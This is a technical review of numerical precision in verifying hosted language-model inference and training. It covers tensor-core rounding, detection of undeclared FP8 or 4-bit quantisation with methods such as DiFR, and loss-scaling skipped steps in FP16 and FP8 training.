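Higher-precision accumulation therefore makes the part of the tolerance that depends on the order of addition very small, but it cannot reduce the final rounding error, whose size depends on the storage format. Just above 1.0, each stored value can differ from the exact sum by half a spacing, or 0.0039. Two honest runs can differ by a full spacing, so a verifier who compares their stored values has to allow a difference of 0.0078.

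The verifier can avoid most of this slack by keeping its own FP32 sum and working out which bfloat16 values an honest provider could have stored. Suppose all the terms are positive, the verifier's sum is just above 1.0, and the provider's FP32 sum can be up to 0.000015 away on either side. The midpoints between bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so the range contains a midpoint, and allows two stored values, for about one element in 256. The other 255 have only one acceptable value. In a vector of 4,096 values, a cheating provider would have a choice in about 16 places and could hide 16 bits. A tolerance of one spacing either way would let it hide about 800 bytes.

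With random signs, the FP32 error is 64 times larger relative to the sum, so about one element in four has two acceptable values, and the provider could hide about 128 bytes. A measured tolerance would reduce both figures again. Honest runs can still differ by a full spacing on the remaining borderline elements, however precise the accumulator is. Srivastava and colleagues handle borderline values by computing in FP64 and logging which way they round.

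### What GPU matrix units do instead

TAO's formulas assume that every addition rounds to the nearest number, with ties going to the neighbour whose last bit is 0. The tests met this assumption because Yao and colleagues ran them on the GPU's ordinary cores, switching off TF32, a 19-bit format that lets tensor cores take over FP32 matrix multiplications. Models in bfloat16 or FP8 use the tensor cores, which follow different rules.

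Chip makers have not published these rules in detail. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, and Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, worked them out by sending chosen and random inputs to real chips and correcting a software model until it matched every bit of the output. Xie and colleagues tested each instruction on over a million sets of inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis used up to 100 million. An NVIDIA tensor core adds a block of products to the running total in five steps:

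1. It multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total, and shifts all the other numbers right to line up with it.
3. It keeps a fixed number of binary places after the point and drops everything beyond them, without rounding.
4. It adds the remaining digits as whole numbers. This adds no error, so the order within a block does not matter.
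5. It cuts the total down to FP32, again without rounding, and carries it into the next block.

The window, meaning the number of places kept in step 3, differs between chip generations. Suppose a block contains 1.0 and four products that each equal 2^−25. An H100 keeps 25 places and returns the correct sum, 1 + 2^−23. An A100 keeps 24, so it drops all four small products and returns 1.0.

The table lists the windows and block sizes from Khattak and Mikaitis, and the worst-case error calculated from them for 4,096 products. Each product can lose up to one unit in the last place of the window, and each block can lose one more unit when the chip cuts the total in step 5.

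| Chip (architecture) | Inputs | Products per block | Places kept | Worst-case error (× M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta) | FP16 | 4 | 23 | 0.00061 |
| A100 (Ampere) | FP16, bfloat16 | 8 | 24 | 0.00031 |
| L40S (Ada Lovelace) | FP16, bfloat16 | 8 | 24 | 0.00031 |
| L40S (Ada Lovelace) | FP8 | 16 | 13 | 0.53 |
| H100 (Hopper) | FP16, bfloat16 | 16 | 25 | 0.00015 |
| H100 (Hopper) | FP8 | 32 | 13 | 0.52 |
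| B200 (Blackwell) | FP16, bfloat16 | 16 | 25 | 0.00015 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | FP8 | 32 | 25 | 0.00014 |

For FP16 and bfloat16, the results are close to TAO's worst-case figure of 0.00024, although the V100 and A100 exceed it. An honest provider using an A100 could in principle exceed a bound meant to cover every chip an honest provider might use.

FP8 accumulation is much less accurate on Ada Lovelace and Hopper chips. The running total sits in an FP32 register but has only 14 significant bits, so when the total is 64, the chip drops any part of a product smaller than 0.0078. Xie and colleagues connect this to the unstable training that the AI company DeepSeek reported on Hopper chips. They advise developers to use the FP16 or bfloat16 instructions for FP8 inputs on these two architectures, although this is slower. NVIDIA widened the FP8 window to 25 places in Blackwell.

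An FP8 result depends on the instruction used as well as the chip. On the H100, Khattak and Mikaitis found one instruction that uses the 13-place window and another that converts the inputs to FP16 and uses the 25-place window. The second instruction also splits 32 products into two groups and adds the running total at the end, with rounding to nearest. Two honest H100 owners whose libraries use different instructions could get noticeably different FP8 sums.

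The order in which a program adds the blocks also matters, because the running total helps set the window. Cankaya's software emulation of whole models matches GPU results bit for bit, which required adding the blocks in exactly the same order as the GPU program. Some programs, such as FlashAttention 2, also start a block from an existing total, while most others start from zero.

AMD's MI300X rounds the shifted-out digits down, towards minus infinity, when it combines a block's FP16 or bfloat16 products with the running total. Under the procedure Xie and colleagues describe, if the products sum to 1.0, a running total of −2^−60 gives 1 − 2^−24, while a running total of +2^−60 gives exactly 1.0. An NVIDIA chip returns 1.0 in both cases. Xie and colleagues warn that the MI300X's one-sided rounding can bias results, and they found that AMD had changed the rule for FP8 to reduce the problem.

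Dropping digits, as NVIDIA's chips do, can also bias the total, whereas TAO's probabilistic bound assumes that errors average zero. If all the terms are positive, dropping digits can only lower the total. For 4,096 positive FP16 products in a single chain, with an average loss of half a unit per product, an A100 would return a total about 0.00005 × M too low and an H100 about 0.00002 × M too low. These two honest runs would differ by about 0.00002 × M, which is more than the probabilistic tolerance of 0.000015 × M. The bias is smaller in sums with mixed signs, because dropping digits lowers positive terms and raises negative ones.

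Calling this "rounding towards zero" would not be accurate either. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) describes tests in which tensor cores matched none of the standard rounding modes. On Volta and Turing chips, for example, 2 − 2^−40 came out as 2, while true rounding towards zero would give the next representable number below 2. The chip dropped the small term before adding, so the term could not affect how the total was rounded.

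Small details of this arithmetic often change FP32 results. The A100 adds each product without first rescaling it to have one digit before the point. Earlier models of the chip assumed that it did rescale, and Khattak and Mikaitis found that a model with this mistake differed from the real chip in 9.6% of one set of bfloat16 tests. If each of these differences is a single FP32 spacing, rounding to bfloat16 would erase nearly all of them and leave about one stored value in 700,000 wrong by a full bfloat16 spacing.

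### Quantised models and stochastic rounding

Yao and colleagues do not try to cover undeclared quantisation, in which a provider converts the model to a coarser format without disclosing it. They would accept a quantised model if the published commitment lists it as a separate model with tolerances measured in that configuration. Their discussion does not mention mixed precision. An honest bfloat16 run also needs a separate listing with its own measured tolerances, because the error from its final rounding alone can be 16 times the worst-case FP32 bound. Yao and colleagues also warn that a new chip or library version can push honest results outside the measured tolerances, so the owner would have to measure them again.

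In the earlier example of two FP32 sums one millionth apart, only about one stored bfloat16 value in 7,800 differs, so new measurements in bfloat16 would give zero for every percentile up to the 99th. The 100th percentile would be a full spacing if the output contained even one flip. Multiplying by 3 would leave the zeros unchanged and raise the one spacing to three. If a new input raised the share of honest mismatches above 1%, the 99th percentile would rise from zero to a full spacing, and an honest provider would fail. But a cheater could change up to 1% of the elements by three spacings each and pass.

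The measurements also come from whole runs of the model. This mattered little in FP32, where errors did not build up. In bfloat16, each flip can cause dozens more in the next layer, so the tolerance for a late operator would include the effects of all earlier flips. The owner could get a much tighter tolerance for the last step of a dispute by measuring that operator alone, with the same inputs on every GPU.

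TAO assumes round-to-nearest, so its bounds don't cover stochastic rounding as they stand. Stochastic rounding can move a value by almost a full spacing, so its relative error can reach 2u and an honest result could break a bound based on u. Replacing u with 2u repairs both formulas. Stochastic rounding fits the probabilistic bound better than a tensor core's dropped digits do, because its errors average zero by design. The final rounding to bfloat16 would then need a tolerance of 0.0078 × M, compared with 0.0039 × M for round-to-nearest. The measured tolerance would grow more, unless both runs drew the same random numbers. Two honest runs with different random numbers would often round the same sum to different neighbours, so many percentiles would equal a full spacing, which the safety factor would then triple.

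## FP8 and 4-bit inference checked by DiFR

A provider can save memory by declaring one number format and quietly using a coarser one, since FP8 weights take half the memory of bfloat16 weights and 4-bit weights take a quarter. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks for this substitution, which TAO does not try to catch. A single comparison often cannot separate an FP8 run from an honest bfloat16 run, so DiFR adds up small differences over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

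### Why an FP8 switch is hard to see

A model's output text alone reveals almost nothing about its number format. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the text output of four open models from that of their FP8 and INT8 versions (INT8 stores 8-bit integers). Every classifier scored between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing.

Benchmarks give mixed evidence on how much FP8 lowers accuracy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Cai and colleagues measured 78.2% for Llama-3-70B and 77.8% for its FP8 version. In *Sable* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of inference, a simulated FP8 version of Qwen2.5-32B lost at most 0.2 points on MMLU and on a set of school mathematics problems. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 commercial services running gpt-oss-120B and found a larger gap. The six services labelled FP8 or "Turbo" scored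 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 9.0 points lower on the AIME-25 competition problems than the bfloat16 reference. Those services may also have differed in other ways, so a low score does not prove that a provider changed the format.

TOPLOC checks the model's intermediate activations, but its margin between FP8 and bfloat16 is small. Ong and colleagues think the check might be reliable only if the provider and the verifier use the same device configuration and attention implementation.

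A rough calculation shows why the margin is small. Rounding a weight to E4M3 typically changes it by 2% to 4%. If the errors are independent and the products have random signs, a dot product changes by about the same percentage. In TOPLOC's tests, the worst honest bfloat16 run had a mean difference of 4.9%. The FP8 error builds up from layer to layer, so the final difference is probably larger than 4%, but it is still close to the honest extremes. Most honest runs differ much less than the worst one, so a verifier can learn more from many comparisons than from one.

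### How DiFR scores a token

The basic version, Token-DiFR, needs only the text and a shared random seed:

1. The customer sends a seed with the request, and the provider uses it to generate the Gumbel noise for sampling, as in TOPLOC v2. A token's total is its logit (the model's raw score) plus its noise times the temperature, which sets how random the choice is.
2. As in TOPLOC, the verifier runs the whole text through its own copy of the model in a single pass, here in bfloat16, which gives the logits at every position.
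3. The verifier generates the same noise from the seed, applies the same filters against unlikely tokens, and finds the token that it would have chosen.
4. The score is the verifier's highest total minus the total of the provider's token. If both chose the same token, the score is zero. The verifier caps very large scores, including those for tokens that its own filters would have removed.
5. The verifier averages the scores over a sample of tokens and compares the average with a limit set from honest runs.

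Suppose the verifier's totals are 12.31 for "large" and 12.28 for "big", and the provider chose "big". The score is the difference, 0.03, which ordinary rounding could easily cause. If rounding changes each total by at most e, the provider's token can trail the verifier's by at most 2e, because one total can rise by e while the other falls by e. This limit may not hold for a token near the edge of a filter, because a tiny change in probability can admit or remove it. This may be why about one honest token in 10,000 has a score near 2.

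Choosing a token is like rounding the logits very coarsely, where rounding the other way gives a different token. Counting the tokens that differ would already be a usable check, but the size of the gap between the two candidates adds information. If the logit error doubles, about twice as many near ties reverse and each reversal leaves a gap about twice as large, so the average score grows roughly fourfold.

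The seed also makes cheating harder. A verifier without it can only check how probable the chosen tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues reduced that check to little better than chance by lowering the temperature of a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B from 1.0 to 0.89. The model then picked likely tokens more often, which hid the damage caused by the coarse weights. Token-DiFR still detected the switch, because the seed let the verifier determine which token the noise should have produced.

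At temperature zero, sampling adds no noise, so a customer can check any provider of an open model without the provider's cooperation. A dishonest provider could then run the proper model only for requests at temperature zero. According to the 2026 conference abstract of *DiFR*, a shared seed lets a verifier check any logged request afterwards, at any temperature.

### Comparing activations

Token-DiFR gives no information about the underlying arithmetic when the provider and verifier choose the same token. Activation-DiFR compares the activations, the numbers the model computes for each token inside its layers. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, which reduces thousands of activations to a short list of, for example, 8 or 32 numbers. The provider sends its list, and the verifier computes the straight-line distance between that list and its own.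 The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such random projections roughly preserve the distances between the original vectors.

The distance depends on absolute differences, so the small entries that TOPLOC has to leave out do little harm here.

Activation-DiFR also needs less data than TOPLOC. It detects an FP8 cache almost perfectly on Llama 3.1 8B when the provider sends 0.375 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needs 0.75. Activation-DiFR does not need a matching sampling seed, but the provider has to change its software to record the lists. Like TOPLOC, it cannot show how the provider chose the tokens.

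### How many tokens each switch needs

Karvonen and colleagues generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts with three models. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random sample from a cheating provider scores higher than a random honest sample, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also calculated AUC using only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest samples, again with 0.5 as chance. The table gives both figures for their hardest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

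| Method | Tokens | 4-bit weights: AUC | 4-bit weights: AUC, at most 1% false alarms | FP8 cache: AUC | FP8 cache: AUC, at most 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| Token-DiFR | 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
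| Activation-DiFR | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| Activation-DiFR | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but that AUC covers all false-positive rates. A verifier that must keep false accusations rare needs closer to 1,000 tokens. Detecting an FP8 cache takes about ten times as many.

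In the runs behind the FP8 columns, only the key-value cache, which stores results the model reuses for each new token, was in FP8. The weights stayed in bfloat16, although most customers would worry about a switch to FP8 weights. Karvonen and colleagues also ran models with FP8 weights but published only the raw scores for them. The next table compares those scores with scores from honest bfloat16 runs, all checked on a single H200. The 99.9th percentile is the score that only one token in 1,000 exceeds.

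| Provider's set-up | Llama 3.1 8B: matching tokens | Llama 3.1 8B: 99.9th percentile | Qwen3-30B-A3B: matching tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B: 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 | 99% | 0.12 | 99.9% | 0.01 |
| Four H200s | 99% | 0.14 | 98% | 0.72 |
| One A100 | 99% | 0.12 | 97% | 4.02 |
| Four A100s | 99% | 0.15 | 98% | 0.75 |
| One H200, Hugging Face software | 99% | 0.12 | 95% | 5.24 |
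| FP8 weights | 97% | 1.03 | 97% | 1.58 |
| FP8 cache | 97% | 1.11 | 96% | 1.80 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 2.69 | 93% | 3.07 |

FP8 weights scored about the same as an FP8 cache, or slightly closer to the honest runs, so detecting them probably takes at least as many tokens.

For Llama, changing the GPU type, the number of GPUs or the software made almost no difference, and every quantised run stood out from the honest ones. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, some honest runs scored worse than FP8. This model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. A tiny difference can send a token to another sub-network, which might explain the large scores, but Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the model's design or the software was responsible. They did not test batch size separately, though every comparison includes some change of matrix shape because the verifier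 uses a single pass.

### Why more tokens help, and when they do not

Judging from the spread of the published match rates, about 0.6% of tokens differ between honest Llama runs, and about 3% differ when the provider uses FP8 weights. In a sample of 100 tokens, the verifier therefore expects 0.6 mismatches from an honest provider and 3 from an FP8 provider. About one FP8 sample in five contains at most one mismatch, as most honest samples do, so the verifier often cannot tell them apart. In 1,000 tokens, the expected counts are 6 and 30. A verifier that allows up to 15 mismatches would wrongly accuse about one honest sample in 2,000 and miss about one FP8 sample in 500. Longer samples work better because the gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while random scatter grows only with the square root of that number.

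This calculation treats tokens as independent. Karvonen and colleagues approximated independence by drawing tokens at random from many answers. Mismatches may cluster in uncertain passages, so 1,000 consecutive tokens from one answer probably provide less evidence than 1,000 drawn at random from many answers.

Checking more tokens does not remove a systematic difference between honest set-ups. When the provider and verifier both ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H200, about 0.1% of tokens differed, compared with about 3% for FP8 weights. A limit of two mismatches in 300 tokens would misjudge fewer than 1% of honest samples and fewer than 1% of FP8 samples. An honest provider with one A100 differs in about 2.6% of tokens, so separating it from FP8 weights by counting mismatches would take tens of thousands of tokens. With the Hugging Face software, honest runs differ more often than FP8 runs, so a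 mismatch limit that accepts them would also accept FP8 runs, however many tokens the verifier checks.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest baseline for this model. When they included those runs, the FP8 cache became hard to detect, but 4-bit weights were still easy to detect. Before setting the limit, the customer has to decide whether such runs count as honest.

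The baseline can also be set in a way that hides FP8 weights. To save verifiers from measuring many honest set-ups, Karvonen and colleagues suggest running one reference set-up with an FP8 cache and treating the resulting differences as acceptable noise. FP8 weights score about the same as an FP8 cache, so a provider that switched to FP8 weights would usually pass. The shortcut is suitable for catching 4-bit weights but unsuitable for a customer who paid for bfloat16 weights.

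A provider can also cheat on only some requests. If it used FP8 weights for 10% of requests, the share of mismatches on Llama would rise only from 0.6% to 0.84%. To keep false positive and false negative rates at or below 1%, a verifier would need about 27,000 tokens, compared with about 600 if the provider always used FP8. Scoring each long answer separately avoids much of this dilution. Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in a statistical test that compares two models' texts. When 20% of the samples came from an INT8 version, the test detected the switch no more often than its 5% false alarm rate.

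Averaging also works badly for faults that affect few tokens. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that picked one of the two most likely tokens at random 1% of the time. Averaging all the scores could not detect the bug on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but averaging only the most extreme scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

Some models barely change when a provider quantises them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a check that compares summaries released by the provider with an FP16 reference. The check detected most switches to INT8, but on programming questions it caught only 3.6% of them for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

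### An audit of commercial services

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent the same 2,000 prompts to five public services running Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. They scored about 500,000 tokens per service and compared the average scores with those of their own bfloat16, FP8 and 4-bit runs. Groq scored between the bfloat16 run and the run with an FP8 cache, which fits the near-bfloat16 setup it advertises. Silicon Flow, which advertises FP8, scored close to the FP8 run.

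Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score therefore shows that the provider ran something other than the declared computation, but not that it changed the number format. Before accusing a provider, the verifier has to match the template, the tokeniser and the sampling settings.

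### What remains when the provider declares FP8

If a provider openly offers FP8, the customer can agree to one exact set of quantised weights. The provider converts the weights once, before any request arrives, and publishes a hash of the file. The verifier loads a file with the same hash, so the check doesn't need to allow for differences in the weights.

The verifier should also check that the file comes from the advertised model. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, rebuilt an INT8 version of a model from the original weights and matched the existing file byte for byte. The files matched only after Chen used bfloat16 for the division that scales the weights, as the original conversion did. The provider therefore has to declare the conversion rule as well as the hash.

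A hash identifies a file but does not prove that the provider loaded it. Cai and colleagues propose trusted execution environments, in which the hardware certifies the software and weights it runs. In their test on an H100, using such an environment reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. Without such hardware, the verifier still has to recompute some answers.

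Activations cannot be hashed in advance because they depend on the prompt. Some FP8 schemes also calculate the activations' scale during the run, for example from the largest value in the tensor. If two honest runs have identical activations except that the largest differs by one bfloat16 spacing, or 0.4% to 0.8%, the scale changes by the same percentage. E4M3 numbers are 6% to 12.5% apart, so between 3% and 12% of the other activations would round to a different E4M3 value, and the rest would shift slightly with the scale. Storing fixed scales with the weights avoids this and lets the hash cover the scales too.

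The kernels, the GPU programs that multiply the matrices, also differ. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, ran an INT8 model on one RTX 4090 with two kernels and changed nothing else. Each kernel repeated its own results exactly, but the two produced different text on all 64 prompts. INT8 products add up exactly in a 32-bit integer, so the difference had to come from later steps, which multiply the sum by the scales and round it to bfloat16. Across 448 layers, no output differed between the kernels by more than one bfloat16 spacing.

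FP8 kernels have no such limit, because they round during summation. In Chen's tests, only a few INT8 outputs per million differed, regardless of how many products each sum contained. With FP8, up to several percent of outputs differed, and longer sums produced more and larger differences.

Even a tolerance of one spacing can hide real faults. Chen added five plausible errors to the scaling and rounding steps of an INT8 kernel, such as cutting off digits instead of rounding. Four of the five passed every check because each moved an output by at most one spacing. When he restricted the scales to powers of two, which change only a number's exponent, two different INT8 kernels agreed in every bit and generated identical text. The model's prediction error (perplexity) changed by less than 0.5%. The same restriction would not make FP8 kernels agree, because their sums would still round differently.

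When a provider declares FP8, a verifier therefore has to tolerate flips in the activations, differences in any scales calculated during the run, and differences between kernels. It should also re-run the model in FP8, since a bfloat16 verifier would score an honest FP8 provider as if it had switched formats. Karvonen and colleagues always checked against bfloat16, so their results do not show how much two honest FP8 runs differ, or how many tokens a verifier would need to tell declared FP8 from undeclared 4-bit weights.

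## Loss scaling in FP16 and FP8 training

Loss scaling keeps small numbers from rounding to zero in narrow formats such as FP16. Because of it, a tiny difference between two honest FP16 training runs can make one run apply a weight update that the other skips. Nearly every weight then differs at once, whereas rounding during inference changes a model's numbers a little at a time.

### Why FP16 training multiplies the loss

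A training step runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a measure of the model's error. A backward pass then works through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The optimiser uses the gradients to update the weights.

Many gradients are too small for FP16 to represent. Its smallest positive number is 2^−24 (0.00000006), and round-to-nearest turns anything below half of that into zero. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) proposed multiplying the loss by a factor, called the loss scale, before the backward pass. By the chain rule, this multiplies every gradient by the same factor, which the program divides out before it updates the weights. The paper also kept the main copy of the weights in FP32, because adding an update smaller than about 1/2,048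 of an FP16 weight can leave the weight unchanged.

Some models failed without loss scaling. The image detector Multibox SSD did not train in FP16, but with a scale of 8 it reached an average precision of 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32. A language model needed a scale of 128. In a demonstration from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient in the first layer became zero in FP16 without scaling, and 35.9% still became zero with a scale of 65,536.

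The loss scale is normally a power of two. Multiplying by 2^16, for example, adds 16 to a number's exponent and leaves its significand unchanged, so the scaled number rounds the same way as the original. The backward pass only multiplies gradients by numbers from the forward pass and adds the products, so its rounding errors grow by the same factor. Dividing by the scale at the end therefore gives the same bits as a run without scaling. A loss scale of 1,000 would change the significands, and many values would round differently.

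This does not hold at either end of the range. Below 0.000061, FP16 numbers are a fixed 2^−24 apart, so scaling a small gradient up gives it more significant digits. For example, FP16 stores 0.0000001 as 0.00000012, which is 19% too high, but after scaling by 65,536 the error is at most 0.05%. At the top of the range, scaling can push a value past 65,504, the largest FP16 number.

### How PyTorch adjusts the scale

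The best scale changes during training, so PyTorch, the machine-learning library, adjusts it automatically with a tool called GradScaler. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.cuda.amp.grad_scaler* lists the default values used here:

1. GradScaler multiplies the loss by the scale, which starts at 65,536, and the program runs the backward pass.
2. It divides the gradients by the scale and looks for infinities and NaNs ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity).
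3. If it finds any, it skips the update and halves the scale.
4. Otherwise, the optimiser updates the weights. After 2,000 clean steps in a row, GradScaler doubles the scale.

A single infinite gradient value cancels the update for the whole model. If the trainer adds up the gradients of several small batches before each update, canceling the update discards all of them.

According to the PyTorch documentation, users should expect a few skipped steps at the start and then one every few hundred or thousand steps. With the default values, the long-run average cannot exceed about one skip per 2,000 steps, because the scale can stay level only if it doubles as often as it halves, and each doubling takes 2,000 steps without a skip.

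### When only one run overflows

The largest finite FP16 number is 65,504. The next step up would be 65,536, which the format cannot store, so values at or above the midpoint, 65,520, round to infinity.

Suppose two honest runs add up the same scaled gradient in an FP32 accumulator, and run A gets 65,519 while run B gets 65,521. In FP16, run A stores 65,504 and run B stores infinity. The 0.003% difference between the totals is plausible, because a rounding flip in one FP16 input typically moves a sum of 4,096 products with random signs by about 0.001%. The table assumes that both runs had made 5,000 updates, with 1,500 clean steps in a row.

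| After this step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored gradient | 65,504 | infinity |
| Weight update | applied | skipped |
| Number of updates | 5,001 | 5,000 |
| Loss scale | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| Clean steps in a row | 1,501 | 0 |
| Clean steps until the scale doubles | 499 | 2,000 |

Adam, a widely used optimiser, moves each weight by up to roughly the learning rate in one update. If the learning rate is 0.0001 and only one run applies the update, a weight of 0.01 can differ between the runs by 1%, or about 107,000 FP32 spacings. If both runs applied the update with gradients that differed by 0.1%, the weight would differ by only about 0.0000001, a thousandth as much.

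That batch also never contributes an update to run B, because training moves on to the next one. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and run B's averages lack this batch. With Adam's usual settings, each batch affects the average of the squares for thousands of steps. If the training program lowers the learning rate after each update rather than after each batch, run B's learning rate schedule also stays one step behind for the rest of training.

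The lower scale in run B barely changes its gradients, apart from the smallest ones, but it changes which later steps overflow. Run A is still at the edge of the range, so it will probably overflow soon and skip a different batch. Both runs would then have a scale of 32,768 and one skipped update, but their weights would still differ.

Other rounding differences take longer to appear. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes short training runs repeated with the same seed on GPUs without deterministic settings. The losses of two runs matched for two steps and differed from the third step on. In longer runs of a 150-million-parameter model, the largest gap between two runs on any test set was between 2.6% and 15.6% at various points from step 1,250 to step 7,500.

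A verifier can limit this drift by restarting from the provider's saved weights every few steps. Restarting does not shrink the gap from a skipped step, which appears in full within one step. If the verifier set a tolerance wide enough to accept that gap, it would also accept almost any other single update, including one computed from data that the provider secretly chose.

A brief literature search found no measurement of how often one chip skips a step that a different chip doesn't. The closest work was *EasyScale* (2022), a system designed to train identical models on different types of GPU. It attributes differences between runs to the training framework, the communication between GPUs and the GPU kernels. It also lists framework state that has to stay consistent throughout training, and the loss scale is state of this kind.

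Suppose the largest gradients of two runs restarted from the same weights differ by 0.1%, and lowering the overflow limit by 1% would cause 3% more skips. As a rough estimate, 0.3% of skips would then occur in only one run. With 50 skips in 100,000 steps, the chance of at least one such mismatch is about 14%. If the runs had drifted until their largest gradients differed by 10%, roughly 30% of skips would occur in only one run.

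### Logging and checking skipped steps

PyTorch can save the state of GradScaler, which includes the current scale, the rules for changing it and the number of consecutive unskipped steps. A verifier needs this state to restart a run, but the state does not show which steps the run skipped. The trainer should therefore log the scale at every step and every skip, and publish a hash of the log before the verifier chooses which steps to re-run. The verifier can recalculate the scale for the whole run from its starting value and the list of skips, and reject the log if its scales break the rules. This log is far smaller than a record of individual roundings, because a million steps need only about 500 skip entries.

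To check a step, the verifier loads the provider's saved state and re-runs the step with the logged scale. GradScaler does not unscale gradients stored in FP16, so the overflow happens earlier, when the backward pass rounds a value to FP16. The verifier therefore must record the largest value in the backward pass before that rounding. It then compares this value with 65,520, allowing a margin for honest differences, such as the 0.5% used in the table.

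| Largest value in the re-run | Provider logged a skip | Provider logged an update |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65,192 | Reject | Compare the weights as usual |
| 65,192 to 65,848 | Accept and leave the weights unchanged | Store 65,504 in place of any infinity, then compare the weights |
| Above 65,848 | Accept | Reject |

In the earlier example, the verifier would accept run A and run B, and would follow the provider's choice before checking the next step. The tolerance on the weights can then stay tight. The verifier should set the margin by measuring honest runs on different chips. For an overflow in the forward pass, the verifier needs to apply the same test to the activations, since a smaller loss scale cannot prevent it.

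Without this check, a provider could save computing time by logging skips that never happened, because a skipped step leaves the weights unchanged. It could also drop batches it did not want the model to learn from. Each false skip halves the scale, so ten in quick succession would make it about 1,000 times smaller. The real scaled gradients would then be far below the overflow limit, and the next false skip would fail the check if the verifier re-ran that step.

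### Why bfloat16 usually needs no loss scale

bfloat16 keeps the range of FP32, so ordinary gradients neither vanish nor overflow. PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision package* pairs GradScaler with FP16 and leaves it out for bfloat16 training on CPUs. It also warns that most models first trained in bfloat16 overflow in FP16, which can push the loss scale below 1.

Bfloat16 removes the jumps that skipped steps cause in the differences between honest runs, but it rounds more coarsely than FP16. A verifier who chooses FP16 to make those differences smaller also has to check skipped steps.

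### FP8 scales from past maxima

FP8 training needs more than one loss scale because, as NVIDIA's *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine* explains, an FP8 format can cover the range of any single tensor but not of all tensors at once. NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library therefore gives each tensor its own scale. In E4M3, the scale is 448, the format's largest value, divided by amax, the largest magnitude in the tensor. If amax is 6, the scale is 74.67, which is not a power of two, so a small change in amax alters how other values in the tensor round.

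Finding amax before scaling a tensor means reading the tensor twice. NVIDIA's *FP8 Delayed Scaling* describes how to avoid the second read by calculating the scale from the largest amax of recent steps (1,024 by default). If a new value is too large for that scale, the library clips it to the largest FP8 number, so the overflow does not cause a skipped step. Two runs with scaled values of 447 and 449 would both store 448 in E4M3, the first by rounding and the second by clipping.

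Most differences in amax don't affect the scale, because only the largest value in the history window sets it. If two runs differ in that value, their scales differ until it leaves the window, which can take about 1,000 steps. A 0.5% difference would make roughly 4% to 8% of the tensor's values round to different E4M3 numbers at each of those steps.

A verifier who restarts such a run needs the histories as well as the weights. Each matrix multiplication has five histories, for the input, weight and output in the forward pass and for two gradient tensors in the backward pass. With 1,024 four-byte entries each, the five take about 20 kilobytes in total. According to NVIDIA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the library saves the scales and histories with the model. With empty histories, the verifier would calculate different scales and round differently, beginning at the first step.

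The trainer also has to declare settings such as the scaling method and the window length, which AMD's *FP8 training for Flux models* lists as options on AMD chips. NVIDIA's guide uses a window of 16 steps in an example. By default, NVIDIA's library takes the largest amax across a group of GPUs. Taking a maximum involves no rounding, so the order of the GPUs does not matter. NVIDIA's *Common API* warns that if the trainer turns this sharing off, every GPU has to save its own scales for a restarted run to match.

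In a mixture of experts, a sub-network's history does not advance on a training step when no GPU uses that sub-network. If one honest run sends a single token to a sub-network that is idle in the other run, its history can advance in the first run but not in the second.

If the verifier re-runs each step with the provider's logged scales, its tolerance doesn't have to cover these effects. The verifier would separately check that each logged amax is close to the one it computes.

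### Tile scales in DeepSeek-V3

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes FP8 training in which much smaller groups of values share a scale. Each tile of 128 activations from one token has its own scale, and so does each 128 × 128 block of weights. The program finds the largest magnitude in each group just before rounding, so it needs no history. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) notes that earlier FP8 training schemes had used at most one scale per row.

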